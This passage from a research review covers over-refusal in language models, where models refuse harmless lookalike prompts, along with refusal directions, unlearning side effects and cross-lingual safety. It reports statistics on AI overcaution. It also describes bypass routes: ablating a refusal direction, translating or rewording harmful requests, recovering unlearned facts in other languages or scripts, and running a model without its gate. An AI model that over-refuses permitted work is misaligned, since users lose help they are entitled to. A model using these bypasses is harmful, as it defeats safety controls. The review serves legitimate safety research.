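| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% / 72% | 78% / 77% | 88% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% / 95% | 78% / 95% | 88% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% / 93% | 82% / 91% | 92% / 91% |

Contrastive learning made every model answer more lookalike prompts, with little loss of safety. The paper reports one of the results behind the small model's average as both 83% and 93%, and the table uses the lower figure. Adding the lookalikes directly to the data helped only Qwen2.5-7B, so the benefit of contrastive learning did not come just from showing the models more prompts. However, Llama 3 8B lost 2 to 6 percentage points on five question-answering tests, and an automated judge preferred its replies to those of the ordinarily trained model only 46% of the time.

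Lu and colleagues also try to prove that pushing hidden states apart must reduce the kernel, but one step of the proof fails. They show that A ≤ B and B ≥ C, then conclude that A ≤ C, which does not follow. The measured fall in the kernel is much better evidence.

The method worked less well when Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) retested it on Gemma 7B and two Llama 2 chat models in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons on lookalikes, and produced fewer safe replies on both safety tests for all three models. Lookalikes with helpful replies made up a fifth of their ordinary fine-tuning examples, compared with about 1% when Lu and colleagues added lookalikes to their data. Contrastive learning may therefore add little when the training data already contain many such examples.

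### From one refusal direction to a shared core

Harmful prompts and lookalikes might overlap because the model computes many kinds of refusal in the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) described an especially simple version of this idea. A direction is a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's hidden state or remove from it. The paper identified one such direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

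Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated structure in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unfinished questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. Each direction was the average hidden state for 32 prompts the model should decline minus the average for 32 harmless prompts. If refusal had a single direction, the cosines between these directions would have been close to 1. They were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs of directions were nearly at right angles.

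Joad and colleagues then broke the hidden states down with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each state as a combination of a few active features. A small core of features was active across many categories of refusal, while others appeared only in particular domains or styles, such as the legal disclaimers that accompany refusals to give professional advice.

Removing directions provided more evidence of a shared core. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction learned from one category, Gemma 2 9B answered at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, and Llama 3 8B answered 14% to 39%. Qwen 7B varied much more, from 1% to 74%. Removing a direction learned from a mixture of all 11 categories made the three models answer 70% to 87% of the prompts.

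Adding directions was less informative because every direction led Gemma to refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Differences between directions are hard to detect when refusal rates are so close to 100%. The experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have a different structure.

A shared core would help explain how a refusal learned in one domain spreads to others. If a training example about burglary strengthens features that the model also uses to refuse requests about fraud, both refusals become more likely. The domain-specific features would limit the spread. But adding or removing a direction only shows how a trained model produces refusals, so researchers have to look at gradients to find out how training spreads them.

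### How harmful prompts pull harmless ones toward refusal

Chen and colleagues measured whether training on harmful prompts would push a lookalike toward refusal or toward a helpful reply, a distinction that Lu and colleagues' unsigned kernel could not make. They defined a margin m, the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful reply. One training step on harmful prompts changes the margin for a harmless prompt by about

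$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar{g}$$

Here ḡ is the average gradient from training the model to refuse harmful prompts. The other two gradients are for the harmless prompt, the first paired with a refusal and the second with a helpful reply. If ḡ overlaps more with the refusal gradient than with the helpful one, the training step shifts the model toward refusing the harmless prompt. This can happen even if every label in the training data is correct.

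To test the theory, Chen and colleagues took 200 harmful prompts and 200 lookalikes that were not used in training. They checked whether each lookalike met a condition that guarantees a pull toward refusal when training steps are small enough. Across three models and five stages of training, 70% to 84% of the lookalikes met it. The others might still have moved toward refusal, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

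They also took a gradient step on the harmful prompts and compared the predicted changes in margin with the real ones. The rank correlation was only 0.24 to 0.37, depending on the model, so the predictions accounted for at most about 14% of the variation in how the prompts ranked. The theory therefore explains the general pull toward refusal much better than it predicts which harmless prompts will move the most. Predictions about a full training run could be even less accurate, because the step used plain gradient descent, while the actual training adjusted the step size separately for each weight.

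Refusals often repeat the same phrases, which could make their gradients similar whatever the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by measuring how much of the gradients' total squared size lay along ten main directions. The share was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals, 57% for ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and 29% for the ordinary prompts with helpful replies. Repeated phrases therefore account for part of the similarity, and the harmful prompts add more.

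Weakening the harmful gradients made the model refuse fewer harmful prompts and fewer harmless lookalikes, as the theory predicts. When Chen and colleagues halved the weight of the harmful examples in Llama 2 7B's training, the share of prompts the model answered in one set of lookalikes rose from 92% to 97%, but its share of safe replies on one test of harmful prompts fell from 96% to 86%. In another version, they kept the harmful examples at full weight and removed the part of the lookalikes' gradients that lay along the ten main directions of the harmful gradients. The share of safe replies on the same test was then 95%, and the model answered about 1 to 6 percentage points more prompts in four sets of lookalikes and 1 point fewer in the fifth. Reducing the overlap preserved safety better than training less on refusals, but it reduced over-refusal only modestly.

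### How error spreads from a forgotten example

Overlap also determines how far unlearning spreads. Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked this out for linear regression in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. In linear regression, the model's prediction is θ · x, the inner product of its weights and the input. The gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights is x, so the kernel between two examples is the inner product of their inputs.

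Suppose a developer uses gradient ascent to remove one example, x_f, by changing the weights to increase the error on it. Each step moves the weights along x_f and shifts the prediction for a retained example x_q in proportion to x_q · x_f. If both examples have length 1 and s is their inner product, the shift for x_q is s times the shift for x_f. Longer training increases both shifts but leaves their ratio unchanged.

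Dolgova and Stich measured the damage as the extra squared error compared with a model retrained without x_f, so their result describes collateral forgetting. With enough training data, this is approximately

$$\text{excess error at } x_q \approx c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

σ² is the amount of noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten example and on how long and how strongly it is unlearned, but not on x_q. The square appears because a shift of s in the prediction adds s² to the squared error, while the other terms nearly average out. The table compares this result with Shepard's exponential law of generalization, with 1 − s as the distance and an exponential that starts with the same slope.

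| Similarity s | Shift in prediction, relative to x_f | Excess squared error, relative to s = 1 | Exponential with the same initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Both curves fall quickly at first and then level off, and they are almost identical near the forgotten example. They separate further away because only the squared curve reaches zero, which happens when the two examples are at right angles. An exponential also falls by the same factor over equal distances, while the squared curve falls by a factor of about 3 between similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and by 25 between 0.5 and 0.1.

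The shape of the curve also depends on what each axis measures. If the excess error is plotted against the angle between the examples instead of 1 − s, it forms a bell with a rounded top, like the curves that Ghirlanda and Enquist found to fit most animal data better. Plotting the shift in prediction instead of the squared error against 1 − s gives a straight line.

Training on the retain set may hide some of the damage. Dolgova and Stich analyzed a simple classifier with at least as many weights as training examples. To make it unlearn some of those examples, they trained it on random labels for them and correct labels for the retained ones. In the long run, the classifier matched a retrained model on every retained training example but could still differ on new examples that overlapped with the forgotten ones, a difference that a developer would miss by testing only on the retain set.

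In another experiment, an image classifier unlearned half of its training images of couches, one of 100 categories. After gradient ascent, it classified 69.6% of all test images correctly, compared with 72.1% for a network retrained without the forgotten images. On new images of couches, its accuracy was only 31.0%, compared with 49.6% after retraining, so the overall average hid most of the damage. When the network unlearned with random labels instead, its accuracy on new images of couches did not fall, but its accuracy on the retained training images of couches was 88.2%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained network. In general, the gap between unlearned and retrained networks was largest for images similar to the forgotten ones.

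Random labels do damage partly because they are the wrong target. A network trained without the deleted couches would still recognize many of them, because it would have learned from other couches. Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with predictions from a small network trained on retained images. When those images were the ones most similar to the deleted couches, the unlearned model recognized 53% of the deleted couches, close to the 47% for a network retrained without them. When the images were chosen at random, it recognized only 20%.

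The proofs cover linear models and the experiments cover image classifiers, so the squared law remains a hypothesis for language models. Applying it to them would require replacing the inner product of the inputs with the kernel, which might change during a long unlearning run.

### Changing the overlap between subjects

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran a controlled experiment to test whether overlap causes collateral damage in language models. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, varying how entangled each model's representations of biology were with its representations of other subjects. They then made every model unlearn biology using the same methods and data.

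To reduce entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including one of its 32 attention heads. During the special training, articles on biology changed only the weights in this reserved part. For some articles on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. One model had no special training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. More special training moved the hidden states for biology further from those for other subjects, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

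Wybitul and colleagues compared the models after the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. They measured the side effects as the rise in loss on text about unrelated subjects.

| Unlearning method | Cost in the least entangled models compared with the most entangled one |
|---|---|
| Raising the loss on biology text while training on retained text | About 4 times lower |
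| Pushing hidden states for biology text toward random directions | About 4 times lower |
| Moving the weights away from their original values while training on retained text | About 1.3 times lower |

The first method gave the clearest result. The most entangled model suffered the most damage at every level of forgetting, and the models fell into two groups that matched their entanglement. The second method did very little damage, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. Under this method, the model with 20% special training also did about as well as the least entangled models, which the theory does not predict. For the third method, the differences were within the margin of error.

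All six models learned from the same articles, so differences in the data cannot explain these results. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. It concentrated knowledge of biology in a small part of the network, which could by itself make that knowledge easier to remove. They also measured entanglement by comparing hidden states and did not calculate the kernel. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that shared structure increases collateral damage, but does not test whether the kernel predicts which answers will get worse.

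Unlearning damaged the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than their knowledge of unrelated subjects. The least entangled models lost the least of this knowledge under the first and third methods, but the results for the second were unclear. The unlearning data contained no articles from these fields, so nothing in the training preserved the models' knowledge of them.

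## Unlearned facts asked for in other words and languages

Overlap between subjects makes unlearning hard to contain, but unlearning also relies on overlap between different ways of asking for the same fact. In experiments, suppression often weakens when a question about a forgotten fact is reworded or translated, even though the model should be just as unable to answer it. How much it weakens depends on the unlearning method, the languages and even the script.

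### Translating the question and the answer

The broadest evidence comes from Skow and colleagues, who built much of their benchmark on TOFU, a standard collection of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned small models from three families (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 and Llama 3) on the facts in one of 27 languages at a time. They then made each model unlearn some of the facts in the same language and tested it in 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have little training text.

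The study compared three unlearning methods, all of which also train on the retain set. SimNPO lowers the probability of the old answers, GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set, and RMU pushes the hidden states for forget text toward a random direction. Each run stopped once it had closed about 95% of the gap to a retrained model in the language used for unlearning. The first three rows of the table show removal, which is 100% minus residual access.

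| | SimNPO | GradDiff | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal with question and answer in the original language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removal with only the question in another language | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removal with question and answer in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removal | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

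Translating only the question made little difference. Translating the answer too, as most people using another language would want, left far more of the facts accessible under SimNPO and RMU. In the language where unlearning worked least well, RMU left about three quarters of the original access on average, even though unlearning looked complete in the original language.

Learning had spread in a similar way. Fine-tuning in one language raised the likelihood of the correct answers by 0.82 in that language, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. A plausible reason for both patterns is that the training text contains the answers in only one language. Training changes the probabilities of those words directly but affects their translations only through whatever the two languages share inside the model.

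GradDiff has the highest score in the table, 110.5%, because its unlearning went too far. Residual access was negative on average, meaning that the models gave the correct answers a lower probability than models that had never seen the facts. Even with an average above 100%, GradDiff still left 26.2% of the original access in the worst language.

Forgetting can also reach every language because the model has lost much more than the forget set. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), models trained with gradient ascent in English or Japanese could reproduce almost none of the forgotten answers in any language tested, but they scored similarly low on answers they were meant to retain. Another experiment used negative preference optimization to unlearn in Arabic. The model's retained answers then scored 0.596 in Arabic but only 0.030 on average in other languages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that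 measures overlap with the correct wording. Tests in Arabic alone would have missed nearly all of that damage.

### Which languages leak

The models generally lost the most in the languages in which they had learned the most. For each model, Skow and colleagues ranked the other languages by how much the likelihood of the correct answers rose during learning and by how much it fell during unlearning. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.86 to 0.99 when only the question was in another language, and 0.35 to 0.90 when the answer was too. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a model has little to lose in a language in which it learned little. A large fall also doesn't mean complete removal, and fewer than 20% of the other combinations of question and answer language reached the level of removal seen in the original language.

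Many, but not all, of the worst leaks were in languages with little training text. After RMU, 27 of 70 models kept the largest share of access in Russian, and 10 did in English. After SimNPO, no language stood out. The worst leak was in Kannada in five models, and in North Levantine Arabic and Kamba in four each. A developer who checks only rare languages, or only common ones, could therefore miss the worst leak.

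*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly stays within one language, with some spread between closely related or well-resourced pairs such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that unlearning spreads more between languages that share a script or language family. It can also spread more in one direction than the other, depending on how much of each language was in the pretraining data. The same patterns appeared in Gemma 2 9B, though in a single run.

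*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests that forgetting spreads from one language to another when the model uses overlapping parameters to represent a fact in both, and that traces of the fact remain when the overlap is incomplete. This explanation is close to the kernel account, which also allows forgetting to spread more in one direction than the other.

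### The same question in another script

People often write Hindi in Latin letters instead of its own script, Devanagari. Skow and colleagues had models unlearn facts using Hindi questions in one of the two scripts, with the answers always in Devanagari. One question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, mainly writes in. After unlearning with Romanized questions, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was Romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. The contrast remains in log-odds, which allow for the Devanagari likelihood starting near its maximum. They fell by about 7 or more for the Romanized question and by only about 1.1 for the Devanagari one.

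This is a serious problem for any gradient based on meaning alone. The two questions contain the same words and mean the same thing, so they sit at the same point on a scale of meaning, yet suppression is almost total for one and almost absent for the other. No curve can take both values at one point, and their average would describe neither question. The scale needs at least one more dimension, for the form of the question. Renewal might also explain the result if the model first learned the fact in Devanagari.

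The example is probably extreme, since translating just the question into another language usually left only about 9% of the original access. Skow and colleagues also ran the Hindi experiment for a fixed 100 training steps instead of stopping at their usual level of forgetting, so the amounts aren't directly comparable. But they also found that suppression depended on script when they tested 318 facts in two model families, unlearning in each script in turn. The likelihood of the answers fell by a further factor of about 400 with SimNPO and 3,900 with RMU when unlearning and testing used the same script rather than different ones. Suppression therefore depends strongly on script, but these factors don't show how much access usually survives in the other script, because the likelihood could have fallen a long way in both.

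### Rewording the question

Rewording a prompt within one language can also change how likely a model is to give the unlearned answer. After unlearning, one of Skow and colleagues' models gave the correct answer a likelihood of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me the full name of the author". The likelihood was 0.621 when the prompt instead asked "What is the full name" and listed the birth details in a different order.

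Their benchmark has 25 paraphrase types, including a control that leaves the question unchanged. They compared nine types by checking which version of the same question made the model assign the correct answer a higher likelihood. A type's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

| Change to the question | Win rate before unlearning | Win rate after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb, such as adding "might" | 77.7% | 67.6% |
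| Moving information into or out of a subordinate clause | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Sentence form, such as a command instead of a question | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Modal-verb questions left the unlearned facts most accessible in all three model families, but their advantage was even larger before unlearning. These questions were evidently easy for the models to answer. The other three changes in the table gained a few points after unlearning, though some of that gain may be an artifact, because one type can lose comparisons only if others win them. The modal-verb result also comes from only 28 questions. The ranking therefore shows which wordings a tester should try, but it is weak evidence that unlearning is less effective against particular grammatical changes.

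How much the model forgets in the original wording seems to matter more. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) used several methods to make a small Llama model unlearn 40 TOFU questions, then tested it on versions reworded by a GPT model. Before unlearning, it correctly answered 82.5% of the original questions and 50% of the reworded ones. After most of the methods, it correctly answered only 0.5% to 2.5% of the reworded questions.

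Two methods left much more of the knowledge accessible, especially through reworded questions. After one called PDU, the model answered 8% of the original questions and 37% of the reworded ones, which were about 10% and 73% of its scores before unlearning. After another, BLUR, it kept 44% and 98% of its earlier scores. The methods that almost completely suppressed answers to the original questions also suppressed answers to the reworded ones, while partial suppression affected the reworded questions much less than the originals. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 40 questions. All these methods also reduced the model's correct answers about authors it was meant to remember, from 90% to between 50% and 68%.

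### Choosing languages for unlearning

The obvious way to stop a model from revealing unlearned facts in other languages is to unlearn them in every language the model learned them in. Skow and colleagues tried this with SimNPO on nine models that had each learned the facts in six languages. They compared it with unlearning in English alone and in the best set of three languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully reveal the facts | Answers that are gibberish | Fall in likelihood of retained answers |
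|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Using all six languages reduced leaks the most, but it produced more than five times as much gibberish as using English alone. Three well-chosen languages gave most of the benefit, although the table makes this option look better than it is because it uses the set that turned out best.

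Skow and colleagues choose languages in advance using a similarity margin, which measures how well the model's hidden states align two languages on facts the model should keep. To calculate a set's coverage, they take the largest margin from any language in the set to each language outside it, then average these margins. Their full method, COVER, uses similar measures but learns from earlier unlearning runs how much weight to give each.

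COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less residual access in the other languages than an average set of three languages did. In the best case, residual access was 28.5% instead of 39.2%. For Aya and Qwen, COVER chose the same languages as the simpler coverage score, so similarity between hidden states was enough for the whole gain. The evidence for Llama is weaker. In one test, COVER reduced residual access by 3.8 points, while reusing the languages that had worked best for an earlier set of facts reduced it by 11.3 points. Improvements were also smaller on real news articles with human translations, at 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when the prompts came from the start of an article.

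The languages that work best individually don't necessarily make the best set. In one group of six languages, Japanese was the worst single language for unlearning in all three model families, but the best set of three always included it. A likely reason is that unlearning in the other languages carries over poorly to Japanese. Training on Japanese directly suppresses answers that the model would otherwise still give in Japanese, even if it has little effect in the other languages.

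Skow and colleagues also weighted the chosen languages by how much their gradients overlapped with those of the other languages. This is a more direct use of the kernel idea, but the results don't clearly support it. In a Qwen model that unlearned in English, Arabic and Japanese, full leaks fell from 34.3% with equal weights to 29.6% with unequal ones. Swapping the Arabic and Japanese weights, which should have spoiled their match with the gradient overlap, still gave 30.9%. In Llama, unequal weights reduced leaks from 31.8% to 26.3% but raised gibberish from 5.7% to 18.5%.

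### Gates that recognize a forgotten subject

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and add a gate that checks each question before the model answers. The gate compares the question's embedding with embeddings of the forget set, so how far the suppression spreads depends mostly on the text encoder.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) groups the forgotten questions into clusters and uses a language model to write a refusal rule for each cluster. If an incoming question's distance from the nearest cluster center is above a threshold, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model checks whether any of the three nearest rules applies.

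Pan and Wang compared this system with a classifier that detects forgotten questions from a language model's hidden states. The first figure in each cell is the share of forgotten questions refused, and the second is the share of retained questions refused by mistake.

| Form of the question | Embedding gate with rules | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 92.5% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% |
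| Reworded English | 94.0% / 1.4% | 92.0% / 0.2% |
| French | 93.8% / 1.8% | 49.2% / 0.1% |
| Russian | 94.5% / 4.9% | 11.3% / 0.2% |
| Chinese | 90.7% / 27.7% | 6.7% / 0.6% |

Both systems handled rewording well, but the classifier missed most questions about unlearned facts when they were asked in Russian or Chinese. The gate worked in every language because its encoder had already learned to give translations similar embeddings. But in Chinese, it also refused more than a quarter of the questions about authors the system was supposed to remember. Pan and Wang attribute this to the encoder's embeddings, which don't separate these questions well from the ones the gate should refuse.

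In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) use a gate to decide when to alter the model's hidden states. If a question's embedding has a cosine of at least 0.55 with the center of a forgotten cluster, the system rotates the hidden state away from that cluster's direction. Original and reworded questions gave the same results at every rotation strength tested. The rotation itself depended more on wording, and became weaker when the researchers calculated the directions from a paraphrased copy of the forget set.

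The gate worked just as well when Turani and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple search method that matches words, so it must have been recognizing broad topics. That is enough when the model should forget everything about an author. It would probably do badly with Peleg and colleagues' Challenger facts, where the model should forget details of the disaster but still answer other questions about the shuttle. Turani and colleagues' encoder was also trained mainly on English, so its success with rewording is little evidence of how it would handle translations.

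A gate has something close to a generalization gradient by design, because suppression depends on distance in the encoder's space. The developer sets how far suppression reaches by choosing a threshold, and Pan and Wang chose theirs so that at least 95% of the forgotten questions fall inside it. Researchers who found such a gradient in a gated system would therefore learn little about how language models generalize. The facts also remain in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the gate can recover them.

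## Refusal of harmful requests in other words, languages and tasks

A model that refuses a harmful request should refuse it just as reliably when it is paraphrased or translated. Refusal may carry over better than unlearning does, because an unlearned fact has a different answer in each language and training may never change most of those answers. The features that Joad and colleagues found active across many kinds of refusal, however, could produce refusals in any wording or language. In recent models, rewording a request makes little difference on average. The effect of translation varies far more from model to model, and training in many languages removes most of it.

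### Rewording a harmful request

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests how changing the form of a harmful request affects whether models refuse it. It has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. Its developers made 20 more versions of each request by changing one feature at a time, such as the spelling, vocabulary or language, and tested eight models on the originals and all the new versions. They trained a small language model on human judgments to count a request as answered if the reply gave substantial help, and as refused otherwise. The table shows the share of requests that four of the models answered.

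| Model | Original | Slang | Misspellings | French | Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 42% | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 27% | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 14% | 30% | 26% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 56% | 69% | 74% | 9% |

All versions of a request ask for the same thing, so ideal suppression would give the same figure in every column. Instead, rewording raises the figure for some models and lowers it for others. Slang made GPT-4o answer 12 percentage points more requests and Mistral 7B 11 points fewer. Misspellings hardly affected Mistral but raised Gemma's rate by 12 points. No single measure of distance in wording could rank these changes by their effect in a way that holds for every model.

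*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 earlier models refused harmful requests less often when the grammar of the request changed. More varied training data cut the worst failure rate from 85% to 8%.

Paraphrasing has a smaller effect in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which tested seven open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The researchers turned each harmful request into a template by replacing the words that made it harmful with labeled blanks. They wrote two paraphrases of each template and filled the blanks with various harmful terms. For 200 short, direct requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the paraphrases drew no more harmful answers than the main template. For a second collection, in which requests often come inside an elaborate framing, the paraphrases drew more harmful answers from all seven models, but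 by at most 3.7 points. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing a direct request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing an elaborate one also changes the framing.

These small averages hide a lot of variation between individual prompts. Most templates that produced a harmful answer did so with only some of the terms in the blanks. Such templates accounted for 60% to 100% of all harmful answers, depending on the model and the collection. Testing one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could fail. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) reports a similar problem with harmless prompts. Models accepted some paraphrases of a prompt and rejected others, which the overall refusal rate could conceal.

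Neuwinger and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable reply, so a small change in the chance of refusing between one wording and the next can look like an abrupt end to refusal. Using different terms in the blanks also changes what the user is asking for.

### Poor answers that look like refusals

The largest rise and the largest fall in the *SORRY-Bench* table are both in Malayalam. Gemma 7B answered four times as many harmful requests in Malayalam as in English, while Mistral 7B answered 9%, down from 67% in English. Mistral's rate fell because it handled Malayalam badly, not because it had become safer. The scoring counted any reply without substantial help as a refusal, even if the model had produced nonsense or repeated the request. *SORRY-Bench* reports the same fall in two other models that were weak in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi.

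Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, tried to distinguish refusal from inability to help. They built a set of about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, with English versions. Each scenario, such as a fraudulent appeal for refugees in Goma, had two harmful and two harmless prompts. A judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted ten models' replies by how they handled the risk. One category, incidental non-assistance, covered replies that gave no harmful help only because they were incoherent, incomplete, off-topic or in the wrong language. Many replies in the African languages fell into this category. Human reviewers who checked samples in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels.

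The judge also scored the replies from 0 to 100, giving no safety credit to replies that were merely useless. The first figure in each cell is the average for the African languages and the second is for English.

| Model | Handling of risk | Quality of language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 / 98.8 | 86.2 / 99.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 / 87.5 | 46.8 / 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 / 66.9 | 6.4 / 53.7 |
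| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 / 76.0 | 8.4 / 74.1 |

The strongest model's safety score fell only two points when the language changed, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell 44. Language quality fell along with safety, so it is hard to say how much of Llama's loss comes from harmful help and how much from bad writing. Counting only harmful answers would have made the weak models look much better.

Poor ability in a language gives weak protection against harmful requests, because it disappears as models improve. In *SORRY-Bench*, the models that were better at Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi mostly answered more harmful requests in these languages. GPT-4o was the exception, staying within four points of its English rate. A refusal rate for a language therefore means little unless the model can also answer harmless questions in it, just as residual access to a fact means little if the model never learned it.

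Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful replies. Its safety score in the African languages rose from 50 to 69, and its replies shifted from failing to help by accident toward proper refusals. Training on plain pairs of prompts and replies also raised the score of a second model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, from 51 to 74, but the score fell to 39 when each reply also had to begin with a safety label and a category of harm.

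### Training in 44 languages

Translation affects refusal differently across more recent models. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the HarmBench requests both in English and in translation. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Olmo 3 7B had the widest gap, giving harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests in English but an average of 21.5% across all 60 languages.

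Olmo's rates don't rise steadily as languages become less common. The model answered 8.5% of the requests in French and 10.2% in Chinese, then 35.0% in Slovak and 38.6% in Korean, but only 5.8% in Amharic and 4.1% in Welsh. Incapacity is a likely reason for the low rates in Amharic and Welsh. Olmo may know Slovak and Korean well enough to give harmful help but not well enough to refuse reliably, and may be unable to give much help of any kind in Welsh. If so, harmful answers would be most frequent in languages of intermediate familiarity.

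To close such gaps, Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,000 harmful English prompts into training data in 44 languages. They also filled the blanks in their templates with harmless terms to make ordinary questions in almost the same words, and paired these with helpful answers. Training on both versions should make a model less likely to associate refusal with the surrounding words, such as the filing cabinet and the office in Xue and colleagues' example. Refusals made up about a tenth of the training signal, harmless counterparts and similar requests about a sixth, and general instructions the rest. After this fine-tuning, they ran a round of preference optimization on the model's own replies.

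The evaluation covered 60 languages, 16 of which had not appeared in the safety training. The table shows the share of translated HarmBench requests that received harmful answers before and after training, excluding English.

| Model | 43 languages in the training data | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

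Refusal training also had a strong effect in the held-out languages. They ended at most 1.2 points worse than the trained ones, which is a small difference for a user. In log-odds, however, they received only about 70% of the effect in Apertus and Olmo, though nearly all of it in Llama.

The averages also hide a few languages where it weakened a great deal.

| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
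|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | Yes | 8.1% → 1.1% | 35.0% → 1.4% | 16.4% → 2.0% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 5.8% → 23.1% | 15.3% → 3.6% |
| Bosnian | No | 10.1% → 0.9% | 31.0% → 1.5% | 20.1% → 1.7% |
| Georgian | No | 13.7% → 1.3% | 6.3% → 1.9% | 21.3% → 2.2% |
| Basque | No | 13.7% → 1.7% | 15.0% → 4.0% | 29.2% → 1.5% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 19.4% → 6.0% | 8.7% → 3.6% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 16.7% → 3.2% | 26.9% → 6.4% |

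Bosnian was an easy test, because the training data included Croatian and Serbian, which are very similar to it. But harmful answers fell almost as much in Georgian and Basque, which have no close relative among the trained languages. Apertus barely improved in Zulu, even though Zulu is related to Swahili, which was a trained language. How closely a language is related to the trained ones is thus a poor predictor of how well the suppression spreads to it. How well the model already knows the language may be a better predictor, since Hausa and Zulu have little training text. The reduction seems roughly equal across most languages, with a few exceptions, rather than shrinking gradually with distance from the trained languages.

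The strangest result is for Olmo in Amharic, where harmful answers became four times as common even though the training included Amharic. The training data mostly taught the model to give helpful answers, and may have improved its Amharic before it learned to refuse in that language. This would have moved Olmo from the far end of the hump toward the middle.

The effect on over-refusal depended on the model. Across the 60 languages, Apertus refused an average of 10.3% of the harmless counterparts before training and 6.3% afterward, while Llama's rate rose from 4.5% to 5.3%. Olmo's rate rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after fine-tuning, and preference optimization lowered it only to 19.8%. In English, Olmo's rate stayed at about 10% throughout, so testing only in English would not have revealed the increase. The true rates may be lower, because native or fluent speakers with safety expertise agreed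 only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless. The models also got worse at mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4%.

### What English alone achieves

The 44-language training added a large amount of safety data as well as many languages, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the variety of languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared training in English alone with training in English and other languages, and looked for the parts of a network that might carry refusal from one language to another.

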